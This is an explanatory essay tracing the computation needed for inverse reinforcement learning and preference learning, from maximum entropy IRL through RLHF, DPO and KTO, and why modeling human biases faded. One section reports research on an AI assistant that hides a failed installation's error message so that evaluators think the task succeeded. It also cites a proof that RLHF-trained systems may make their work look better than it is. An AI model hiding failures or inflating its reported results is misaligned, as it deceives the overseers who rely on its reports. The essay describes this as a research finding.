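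The road network had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. If a route can be 300 segments long, the backward pass for one destination takes 270 million operations. If each of the roughly 1,850 training trips had its own destination, one update would take 5 × 10¹¹ operations, or about eight minutes at a billion per second. Ziebart and colleagues saved time by counting only reasonably good paths. Their predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for a model that applied the Boltzmann rule at each junction and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

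### Updating the reward and the policy in turn

A robot arm has too many possible positions to sweep through, and its designers may not know exactly how it will respond to a command. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated Z from samples:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(pathⱼ)) / q(pathⱼ)

M is the number of sampled paths, and q is the probability of drawing each one. The best paths contribute most of Z, so the estimate is poor if the samples miss them, and random arm movements nearly always do. Finn and colleagues drew their samples from a policy that was still being trained. The robot tries out its current policy, the algorithm uses the results to update the reward, the policy improves a little under the new reward, and the cycle repeats. This method updates the reward during a single run of policy training, instead of solving a whole planning problem for each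 update as earlier methods did. A real robot used it to learn from human demonstrations how to place a dish gently in a rack.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only has to act like an expert should infer a reward. They proved that inferring a reward and then planning with it amounts to finding a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions about as often as the expert. Their algorithm looks for that policy directly. It trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and rewards the learner for actions with a high D. In one common version, the reward is −log(1 − D), which is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.3 at D = 0.9. *Exciting Action* (2024), which applies the method to a simulated humanoid with muscles, explains that in practice training alternates single gradient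 steps on the discriminator and the policy without fully optimizing either.

Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can only output 0.5, so it contains no information about what the expert wanted. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) changed the method to produce a reward that still works when the dynamics of the environment change.

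### Starting from the expert's states

The learner in these methods still has to discover good behavior by trial and error, for a reward that keeps changing. Traditional algorithms solve this problem in full at each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proved that these algorithms can need a number of interactions with the environment that grows as |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps. With 5 actions and 50 steps, that is about 10³⁵ interactions.

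They pointed out that the demonstrations show which states a good policy visits. Someone who knows a few waypoints on the route through a maze can find the rest much faster. Their algorithms therefore start the learner in states that the expert visited, so it only has to learn what to do from there. The number of interactions per update is then proportional to T³|A|² (about 3 million in the same example), multiplied by a factor that depends on the required accuracy and the range of policies and rewards under consideration. Despite the paper's title, the learner still improves its policy through practice, but it no longer has to explore the whole environment.

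A learner that practices only in the expert's states may not learn to recover from mistakes, so in the worst case its total error grows with T² instead of T. Swamy and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing the expert's starting states with ordinary ones, and the combined method learned faster than the standard approach in four of five simulated tasks.

It also requires a simulator that can start from any state, which *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as impractical for many real applications, such as robotics. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tests a substitute in which the learner first follows a policy trained to copy the expert to reach a suitable state. The substitute gave no visible benefit in a humanoid task where that policy performed poorly.

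By this point, researchers could infer a reward from demonstrations without a complete planning run for each hypothesis. But Swamy and colleagues' guarantees are about how closely the learner matches the expert, so a learner that perfectly matches a daily smoker will also smoke every day.

### Comparing two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, changed the evidence instead of the algorithm. They showed people two video clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. To interpret the answers, they used a formula that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952:

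P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

Σr₁ and Σr₂ are the total rewards in the two clips. If a hypothesized reward function gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.88. Elo ratings in chess similarly predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

The rule for comparing two clips is the path rule of Ziebart and colleagues with only two paths in the denominator. The observer has to consider every route a driver could have taken in Pittsburgh, but a person who compares two clips has only the options the researcher chose. To score a hypothesis on a pair of 25-step clips, the observer looks up 50 rewards and adds them up separately for each clip. The observer doesn't need to know the number of states, the transition probabilities or what the person would have done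 in the agent's place.

Planning is still needed before the agent can act, but it happens outside the likelihood. Three processes run in parallel. One trains the agent's policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward estimate, another sends people pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, and the third fits the reward to all their answers so far. A change in the reward therefore changes what the agent is trained to do next, but the observer can score that change without waiting for a planner to finish.

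With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agents learned substantially in most and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some, but in Qbert the agent never passed the first level with human feedback. People also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labor at the US minimum wage, so computation was no longer the main expense.

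Learning the reward separately from planning has a risk, because people judge only the behavior they see. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys.

### From clips to written answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models uses the same formula. A person chooses the better of two answers to a prompt x, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer y a higher score r(x, y). Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores and penalize it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty prevents the model from, for example, writing ungrammatical text to get a higher score.

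Written answers make the planning problem simpler too. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, point out that RLHF treats a whole answer as one action with one reward, although real conversations have many steps. This one-step problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

π₀ is the original model, π* is the best policy, and τ is the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write β for τ, but here β stands for a person's reliability.) The partition function is back, and this time it covers every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵⁰ answers of 500 tokens, so nobody can calculate Z(x) directly.

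*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) avoids the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, which leaves

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(τ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − τ log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose training has doubled the model's probability of writing the first answer and halved that of the second. With τ = 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.8. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until such predictions fit people's answers. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, because the language model is both the policy and an implicit statement of the reward.

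These formulas are still in use. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems that developers aligned with RLHF and its variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to its simplicity and more stable training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry reward model and the DPO loss. The main alternative in recent work, the KTO loss, replaces comparisons with judgments of whether each response is good or bad. *MR-Align* (2025) uses a version of it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

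### The planner returns with a better model of judgment

Adding up a clip's rewards is easy, but people don't always judge clips by the total. In the three-by-three maze, suppose a person wants the agent to reach the bakery and compares two clips that start from the middle of the bottom row. In one, the agent takes two steps along the left route and ends next to the bakery. In the other, it takes two steps along the right route and ends three steps away. Each step has a reward of −1, so both clips total −2 and the formula predicts an even split, but nearly anyone would prefer the left clip.

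Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. When the outcomes of actions are certain, it is

regret = V(start) − (Σr + V(end))

where V is the value of a state to an agent that acts perfectly. The left clip has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 and the right clip has −3 − (−2 − 3) = 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers the left clip is then 0.88.

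Comparing clips by their summed rewards also misses some differences that would change a planner's behavior. If the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, the totals of any two clips of equal length change by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. But a planner with the new reward would walk around the maze forever to avoid ending the game. An ending can also give the agent information about the goal, which is why Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks.

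Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model's average prediction error (log loss) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. However, V depends on the reward, so the observer has to plan again for every reward function it considers. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues computed in advance what a set of policies would encounter on average, then estimated V for each new reward from the best of those policies. Hejna and colleagues judged such methods unsuitable for anything much more complex than a gridworld.

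Contrastive preference learning removes the planner with the same kind of substitution as DPO. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, and regret is the negative sum of the advantages. For a policy that maximizes reward while keeping some randomness, the advantage equals τ log π*(a | s). The observer can therefore replace the advantages with log-probabilities from the policy being trained. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method performed as well as earlier methods based on reinforcement learning and was 1.6 times as fast. *PAWS* (2026) also learns advantages from comparisons of short segments, then trains a policy on whole segments.

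Summed rewards remain the most common choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes this to their simplicity and the amount of research built on them, but acknowledges that regret fits human preferences better. It explores the opposite remedy of making people's judgments fit the model.

### The work in one evaluation

The table compares the work needed to evaluate one likelihood. For methods that apply to a grid, it uses the 14 by 14 grid from earlier sections, with 50 sweeps per planning run, clips of 25 steps, and 120 demonstrated or sampled paths of 50 steps.

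| Method | Work for one evaluation | Amount in the example | Requires a pass over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerated inverse planning | One planning run | 147,000 operations, or 3.7 million for a hyperbolic discounter | Yes |
| Maximum entropy IRL | One backward pass, and one forward pass for the gradient | 294,000 operations | Yes |
| Guided cost learning | Rewards along demonstrated and sampled paths | 6,000 rewards | No |
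| Comparison by summed rewards | Rewards in two clips | 50 rewards | No |
| Comparison by exact regret | One planning run | 147,000 operations | Yes |
| Contrastive preference learning | Log-probabilities of the actions in two clips | 50 log-probabilities | No |
| RLHF reward model | Scores for two answers | Two forward passes | No |
| DPO | Probabilities of two answers under two models | Four forward passes, or two if the original model's results are stored | No |

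As with language models that score actions, methods without a planner do not always need less computation. A reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to read two answers of 500 tokens, a hundred million times as many as a planning run on the grid. But the number of operations grows with the length of the answers, not with the number of states.

The table also leaves out policy training, which RLHF still needs. But this takes only one training run, either on the final reward or alongside reward learning, rather than one for every hypothesis.

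### Errors that fit into a comparison

Although Paul Christiano considered the error model very important, the one in the 2017 paper is very simple. It includes only what a researcher can add to a single comparison with almost no extra computation. Later work has added other errors under the same restriction.

One of these errors is random noise. The formula can represent this noise with β, a measure of the person's reliability that multiplies the difference between the two totals. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so we cannot use the comparisons to tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Most work therefore leaves β out or fixes its value.

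Another is inattention. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂) + 0.05

If one clip is better by 5, the original formula gives a 0.7% probability that a person will choose the worse one. The allowance for mistakes raises this to 5.6%, so a single mistake has much less influence on the learned reward. A researcher could also give each annotator a separate error rate, which would add one parameter per person.

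KTO takes its error model from psychology. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, began with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point:

v(z) = z^0.88 for a gain of z, and −2.25 z^0.88 for a loss of z

The numbers are medians from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. A gain of $10 has a subjective value of 7.6 and a loss of $10 has −17.1, so most people would refuse an even bet between them. KTO replaces the power with a logistic curve, which is easier to optimize. For a good answer, the value is

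λ σ(c (r − z₀))

where r is the logarithm of how much more probable training has made the answer, z₀ is a reference point based on the model's answers in general, c sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ is a weight. A bad answer has its own λ and the opposite sign inside the brackets. Training maximizes the average value, using only labels of "good" or "bad". Across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO performed as well as DPO or better.

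KTO is a widely used training method that builds in a human bias, loss aversion, but unlike the method of Evans and colleagues, it doesn't infer anyone's bias in order to separate it from what the person values. The developer sets the weights and judges them by the quality of the resulting model. That model is trained to please a loss-averse person, not to correct for the loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left out prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, because people who rate an answer don't see the probabilities of the other answers. In their tests, a simple loss that gave good answers +1 and bad answers −1 performed as well as DPO on all but the largest model, so the details of the psychology may not matter much.

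False beliefs fit into the formula as well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an AI assistant that tries to install some software, fails, and hides the error message. An evaluator who sees only the log may think the installation worked. Lang and colleagues replace each total reward with the total the evaluator expects, given what they saw:

P(log 1 preferred) = σ(β (E[G | log 1] − E[G | log 2]))

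G is the total reward of what really happened, and E is an average over what the evaluator believes may have happened. Suppose success has a reward of 4, any failure has a reward of 0, and the evaluator thinks a log without errors means success 80% of the time. The expected reward for such a log is then 3.2. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a hidden failure to a visible one with probability 0.96, although both have a reward of 0. Ordinary RLHF therefore learns a reward that is 3.2 higher for the hidden failure. Lang and colleagues proved that unless an AI optimized on such feedback has a policy that is optimal for the true reward, it will make its work look better than it is, spend effort on making a good impression, or both.

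If the system knows what the evaluator believes, it can interpret the feedback better. In the example, it can infer that 80% of the value of success plus 20% of the value of a hidden failure is 3.2. Values of 4 for success and 0 for a hidden failure fit this, but so do values of 3 for success and 4 for a hidden failure, which would make hiding errors the best policy. A comparison that includes clear evidence of success would show which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback determines the values completely in some situations, while in others no amount of feedback is enough.

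Listing everything an evaluator thinks may have happened would take far too long, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by a few features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that knew they believed the hand held the ball could attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent what evaluators believe, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (late 2026) still treats the gap between how good an agent's behavior looks to an evaluator and how good it is as an error that agents can exploit.

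These beliefs are about what the AI did, whereas in the models of Evans and colleagues they were about the world the person was acting in, such as whether the noodle shop was open. Modeling those beliefs required a planner because the person had to decide where to go.

### Errors that arise over time

The formula can only partly account for impatience. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have discounted later rewards within a clip, or inferred how much each person discounts them. With hyperbolic discounting, this would mean dividing each reward by 1 + kd, where k is the person's discount rate and d is the reward's delay. But k would be hard to estimate from delays of two seconds, and *PAWS* uses short segments because people find it hard to compare long ones reliably.

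Longer clips would not distinguish Alice, who stopped at Donut North on her way to the vegetarian cafe, from Beth, who took a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The two differ only in what they expect their future selves to do. A finished walk contains no future choices, so they would give the same answers to every comparison of complete walks, and the data would not show the error that led them to take different routes.

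The formula also does not account for when the person answers. With β = 1 and the discounted values from the earlier example, Alice would choose the cafe over Donut North with probability 0.67 at her starting point, but only 0.46 at the door of Donut North. A model with one fixed reward for each restaurant, fitted to equal numbers of answers from both places, would predict 0.57 everywhere and so represent a regular change of mind as a weak preference.

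Comparisons can avoid some planning errors, because the person doesn't have to plan. A smoker who compares a year of smoking with a year without it may well choose the year without, even if their daily behavior suggests the opposite. But this works only if the options include the consequences. Someone who compares two unfinished pieces of work has to imagine how each will turn out, and may not look far enough ahead.

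In the maze, someone who looks at most one step beyond the end of each clip sees no difference between the two clips and prefers the left one with probability 0.5. At two steps the probability is 0.73, and at three or more it is 0.88. Using summed rewards corresponds to having no foresight, while using regret corresponds to having unlimited foresight. An observer trying to infer how far the person looks would have to rerun value iteration for every reward function it considers.

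## How far computation explains the retreat from bias modeling

Planning required a lot of computation, the work on biases stayed in small environments, and value learning moved to methods with no planner in the likelihood. The computation required could explain this sequence, but so could other things. Two of the researchers involved, Owain Evans and Rohin Shah, have explained why they changed direction, and neither gave computation as the reason.

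### The researchers' own accounts

Evans told Davey in 2018 that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible in general, to tell which of a person's actions reflect values and which reflect biases. He gave the example of someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party when a friend invites them at the last minute. The person might be biased toward immediate pleasure, or might value living for the moment.

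By then, Evans and Stuhlmüller had begun work on amplification, Christiano's proposal that people use AI systems to think more deeply about decisions. They were also studying factored cognition, which breaks difficult reasoning into small steps that people can follow. Both approaches try to improve people's judgments directly, so neither requires inferring biases from behavior. Evans's interests had started to shift even earlier. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, lists two of his new projects. One aimed to predict the judgments people would reach after long deliberation, using signals easier to collect. The other concerned how human feedback helps a reinforcement learning agent avoid catastrophic or irreversible actions. Neither description mentions a model of biased planning.

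Shah, who had led the attempt to learn biases with a neural network, told Perry in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018) that he had become less optimistic about inferring a utility function from behavior, partly because of that research. He also objected that even a method that worked perfectly would infer values suited to present conditions, and an AI system that kept optimizing them far into the future could go badly wrong. For example, people who value equality now support one vote per person, but if software copies of people became possible, one person could decide every election by making millions of copies.

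Two years later, in an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he no longer accepted his paper's original motivation, that a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function and so researchers had to give it the right one. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. He still expected AI systems to infer people's preferences, but mainly by reading, asking questions and checking their plans with people. He thought watching people perform a task would be much less than a fifth of the work.

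Evans and colleagues had computational demands in mind from the start, since their conference slides set the goal of modeling a range of biases "while maintaining tractability". Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that researchers came to prefer maximum entropy IRL to Bayesian IRL because it scales better to complicated environments. Researchers did choose between these two methods on computational grounds, but both methods assume a Boltzmann-rational person.

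The claim that computational demands ended the bias modeling agenda is an inference from the size of the test problems and the success of methods that need less computation. The accounts of Evans and Shah don't rule it out, since researchers who doubt that a method can work in principle have little reason to complain about its running time.

### Why behavior cannot separate preferences from biases

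In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize the difficulty Evans described. They represent a person as a planner p and a reward function R, which together produce a policy π = p(R). They assume that the observer knows the whole policy and wants to recover p and R.

Take someone in the three-by-three maze who always walks to the bakery by the shortest route. At least three pairs fit this behavior:

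| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| −1 for every step until the bakery | Always chooses the action with the highest value |
| +1 for every step until the bakery | Always chooses the action with the lowest value |
| 0 everywhere | Walks to the bakery whatever the reward is |

All three pairs predict the same step from every square, so further observation can't distinguish them. But under the first pair a machine should take the person to the bakery, under the second it should keep them away from it, and under the third it has no reason to do either. The same construction works for any behavior and any reward function, because there is always a planner that turns that reward into that behavior.

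The problem remains even if we choose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behavior, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so describing the person as hating the bakery and planning as badly as possible is about as simple as describing them as liking it and planning well. A pair whose planner ignores the reward is even simpler, because its program needs little more than a description of the behavior. No pair that fits can be much simpler than that, since a program for the pair can also generate the behavior.

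The true pair is probably more complicated. It would have to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for something, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and don't prove it. They also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short name.

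A faster computer would not affect Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and has unlimited time to check whether a planner and reward fit that behavior. They also considered counting running time as part of complexity, which would make the absurd explanations more complex if they were slow to run. But a planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

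To get any further, an observer needs assumptions about how people plan or what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues made such assumptions when they chose their list of planners, which has no agent that seeks the worst outcome. Shah and colleagues also needed them, because their learned planner recovered almost no reward without them. People seem to manage by assuming that others think as they do. Shah told Perry that this works less well across cultures, and that he had often seen Americans struggle to understand how Indians view family expectations.

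Evidence from inside the agent could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but the action is the same. If she were a computer program, someone could read the code to see which calculation she had made. For a human player, they would first have to work out which brain activity corresponds to which part of the calculation.

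Faster computation can even make the ambiguity worse. With a tool such as memo, a researcher can consider many more biases. Adding a bias can increase the number of pairs of bias and preferences that fit the behavior, but can't reduce it. With a short list of biases, a researcher may be able to identify a person's preferences only because the list leaves out other explanations.

### A wrong model of an easy problem

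If the observer's list of possible explanations leaves out the true one, the observer can be confidently wrong, even in a problem that takes almost no computation. In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans returned to the online book's example of a person who puts off a piece of work until the last possible day. In their version, the person has nine days, doing the work carries a penalty of 1, and finishing it earns a reward R that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. The observer tries to infer R.

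A perfect planner would do the work on the first day or not at all, since waiting only lowers the reward. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who considers the work worthwhile waits with a probability of at most one half each day, because waiting is never better than starting. The probability that they wait six days in a row is therefore at most 1 in 64. A reliable person who considers the work not worthwhile would wait every time. So after six days of waiting, an observer who assumes random errors is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task.

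When the person finally does the work, this observer, like the one in the book, attributes the whole sequence to noise. Random actions reveal little about what someone wants, so the estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes so confident. The two observers differ only in the hypotheses they consider, and a longer deadline would widen the gap between their conclusions.

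Steinhardt and Evans also explain why testing predictive accuracy may not expose a wrong model. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if small flaws reduce its accuracy to 98%, the wrong model scores higher. A richer model might still do better by predicting finer details, such as how the person goes about the task. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge this, but note that in language modeling, models with explicit grammatical structure predicted the next word less accurately than models without it.

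They also had doubts about the data. IRL needs a record of states and actions and a model of how actions change the world. A driving simulator provides both, but videos and history books provide neither in usable form. In a video of two pilots, for example, the observer has to recognize a slight nudge of the controls as an action. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the observer must also decide whether the blow reflects his values. Software that classifies the blow as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of those values.

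Websites mostly record short episodes of what many different people see and click. An observer needs to follow the same person for months to recognize a long-term plan or a regular failure to carry one out. Even a long online record has systematic gaps that faster inference would not fill. For example, it may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed.

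### How much error a model can tolerate

No model of human behavior will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found that it can under certain conditions. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the person's true ones and grows as they differ. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*.

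Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result. If actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data. For example, such a person would be very likely to turn a steering wheel by one precise angle and very unlikely to turn it by almost the same angle. Hong and colleagues consider this too artificial to matter much in practice.

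Their second result excludes such people by assuming that both the person's choice probabilities and the model's are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. On average over possible sets of observations, the error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence)

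where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward, so improving a model of human bias is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward in gridworlds and Lunar Lander, with either simulated biases or data from people. They also describe a simple navigation problem in which the log-concavity condition fails.

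This doesn't contradict the procrastination example, because the bound concerns the model's predictions given the person's true reward. Given that reward, the Boltzmann model predicts waiting with a probability of at most one half, but the procrastinator waits almost every time. The divergence on each of those days is at least 0.69, which is not small. An observer doesn't know the true reward, so it can't calculate this divergence. It can only check how well the model predicts behavior from the inferred reward, and a wrong reward may pass that test.

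Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which modeling errors do no harm, even with unlimited data. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if, for example, both rank all policies in the same order. Their central lemma applies to any model that, if correct, would yield a reward equivalent to the person's true one. When such a model is wrong, it still yields an equivalent reward only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

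A wrong noise level passes this test, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Procrastination fails it, because a Boltzmann model can reproduce the behavior closely with a reward that ranks finishing late above finishing early, the opposite of what the person wants. Such a reward makes working early unpleasant and working on the last day attractive.

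Skalse and Abate analyze the assumed link between reward and behavior, so their analysis applies to every algorithm that uses that link. If the assumption is wrong, a faster algorithm that shares it still infers the same wrong reward.

### The same problem in economics

Economists faced the same computation decades earlier. Evans and colleagues present IRL and structural estimation in economics as two names for one approach. In 1987 John Rust studied when the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, chose to replace engines. The manager had to weigh the money wasted by replacing an engine early against the risk that waiting would lead to a breakdown. Rust used a form of planner-in-the-loop inference called the nested fixed-point algorithm, which searches over possible costs in an outer loop and solves the manager's planning problem for each one in an inner loop. The method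 was practical because the manager had two options and Rust divided mileage into 90 bands, so a sweep through the states took only a few hundred operations.

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions is

Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) = log P(a₁ | s) − log P(a₂ | s)

If 88% of people at the start of the maze step left and 12% step right, stepping left must be worth 2 more, which matches the table of values for the bakery. The researcher can estimate these percentages by counting what people did. The counts also show what people tend to do later, so the researcher can add up the expected future rewards along the observed choices. Calculating this sum requires the matrix inverse that PolicyWalk uses and a correction for the random part of people's choices. Because the transition probabilities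 come from observed behavior, the inverse is the same for every hypothesis about the rewards, and the researcher needs to compute it only once.

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, extended this method to people who discount hyperbolically and may not realize it. They applied it to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which is unpleasant now but may prevent serious illness later, and found evidence of both present bias and naivety about it. Economists had thus estimated a version of Alice's bias from field data without solving a planning problem for each hypothesis.

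Several features of the problem made this possible. The women chose between two options, and a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly recorded facts such as their age and health. Fang and Wang could combine data from many women by assuming that they shared the same preferences and biases, apart from recorded differences. They also used a simple form of discounting, in which one extra factor reduces the value of everything after the present. Each woman has a true value for this factor and a value she expects her future self to have, so the model covers Naive people, Sophisticated people and those in between.

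The method also needs some fact that affects a person's future but not the immediate benefits and drawbacks of the choice. For example, suppose two women find the examination equally unpleasant, but one has a family history of long life and so has more future years to protect. The difference in how often such women have mammograms shows how much weight they give to the future. Without this information, a low rate could mean either impatience or a strong dislike of the examination.

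In 2002, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices alone do not reveal how much people discount the future, even when people have no bias, unless the researcher adds further restrictions. In a 2020 comment on Fang and Wang's paper, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed that its general theorem does not guarantee that data can determine the discounting parameters in any particular model. Avoiding the planner meant that the estimates took much less computation, but it remained unclear whether they measured the bias.

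The approach would also be hard to extend to value learning, because it replaces computation with data. The shopper on the 14 by 14 grid who wants ten items can be in 200,704 states. Observing 50 choices in each state would take about ten million observations, all from people with the same preferences. Economists reduce this number by assuming that people behave similarly in similar states, which is another assumption about how people plan. A machine learning one person's values can't simply combine that person's choices with everyone else's.

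### What cheaper planning would have changed

Planning takes less computation now than when the agenda faded, which allows a rough test of whether computation was the main obstacle. SIPS appeared in 2020 and memo in 2025, and language models began to take over parts of the work in between. Models of false beliefs became common again, but models of impatience and temptation mostly did not. This is only weak evidence against computation as the main explanation, because by then researchers could learn rewards for large models from preference comparisons and had less reason to return to the older approach.

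A better guide is to ask of each obstacle whether it would disappear if planning were free:

| Obstacle | Part played by cost | With free planning |
|---|---|---|
| Small maps and few unknowns | Created it | Larger problems become possible, given a model of the world |
| One best estimate in place of all plausible explanations | Created much of it | The observer can compare every hypothesis on its list |
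| Wrong models of how people choose | Made it worse | Researchers can test more biases, but still have to think of them |
| Too few usable records | Made it worse | Researchers no longer need extra data to avoid planning, but the gaps in the records remain |
| Different preferences and biases that produce the same behavior | None | No change |
| Deciding what counts as a mistake | None | No change |
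| Values that may not suit a different future | None | No change |

The heavy computation that planning requires makes wrong models worse, because it discourages researchers from including biases that are hard to compute and leads them to use approximate planners, whose errors the observer can mistake for features of the person. In the example of the 99 boring days, an approximation that lowers accuracy by two percentage points is enough to make the observer favor the wrong explanation. Exact planning would remove that source of error, but only if the model already included the goal the person was working toward.
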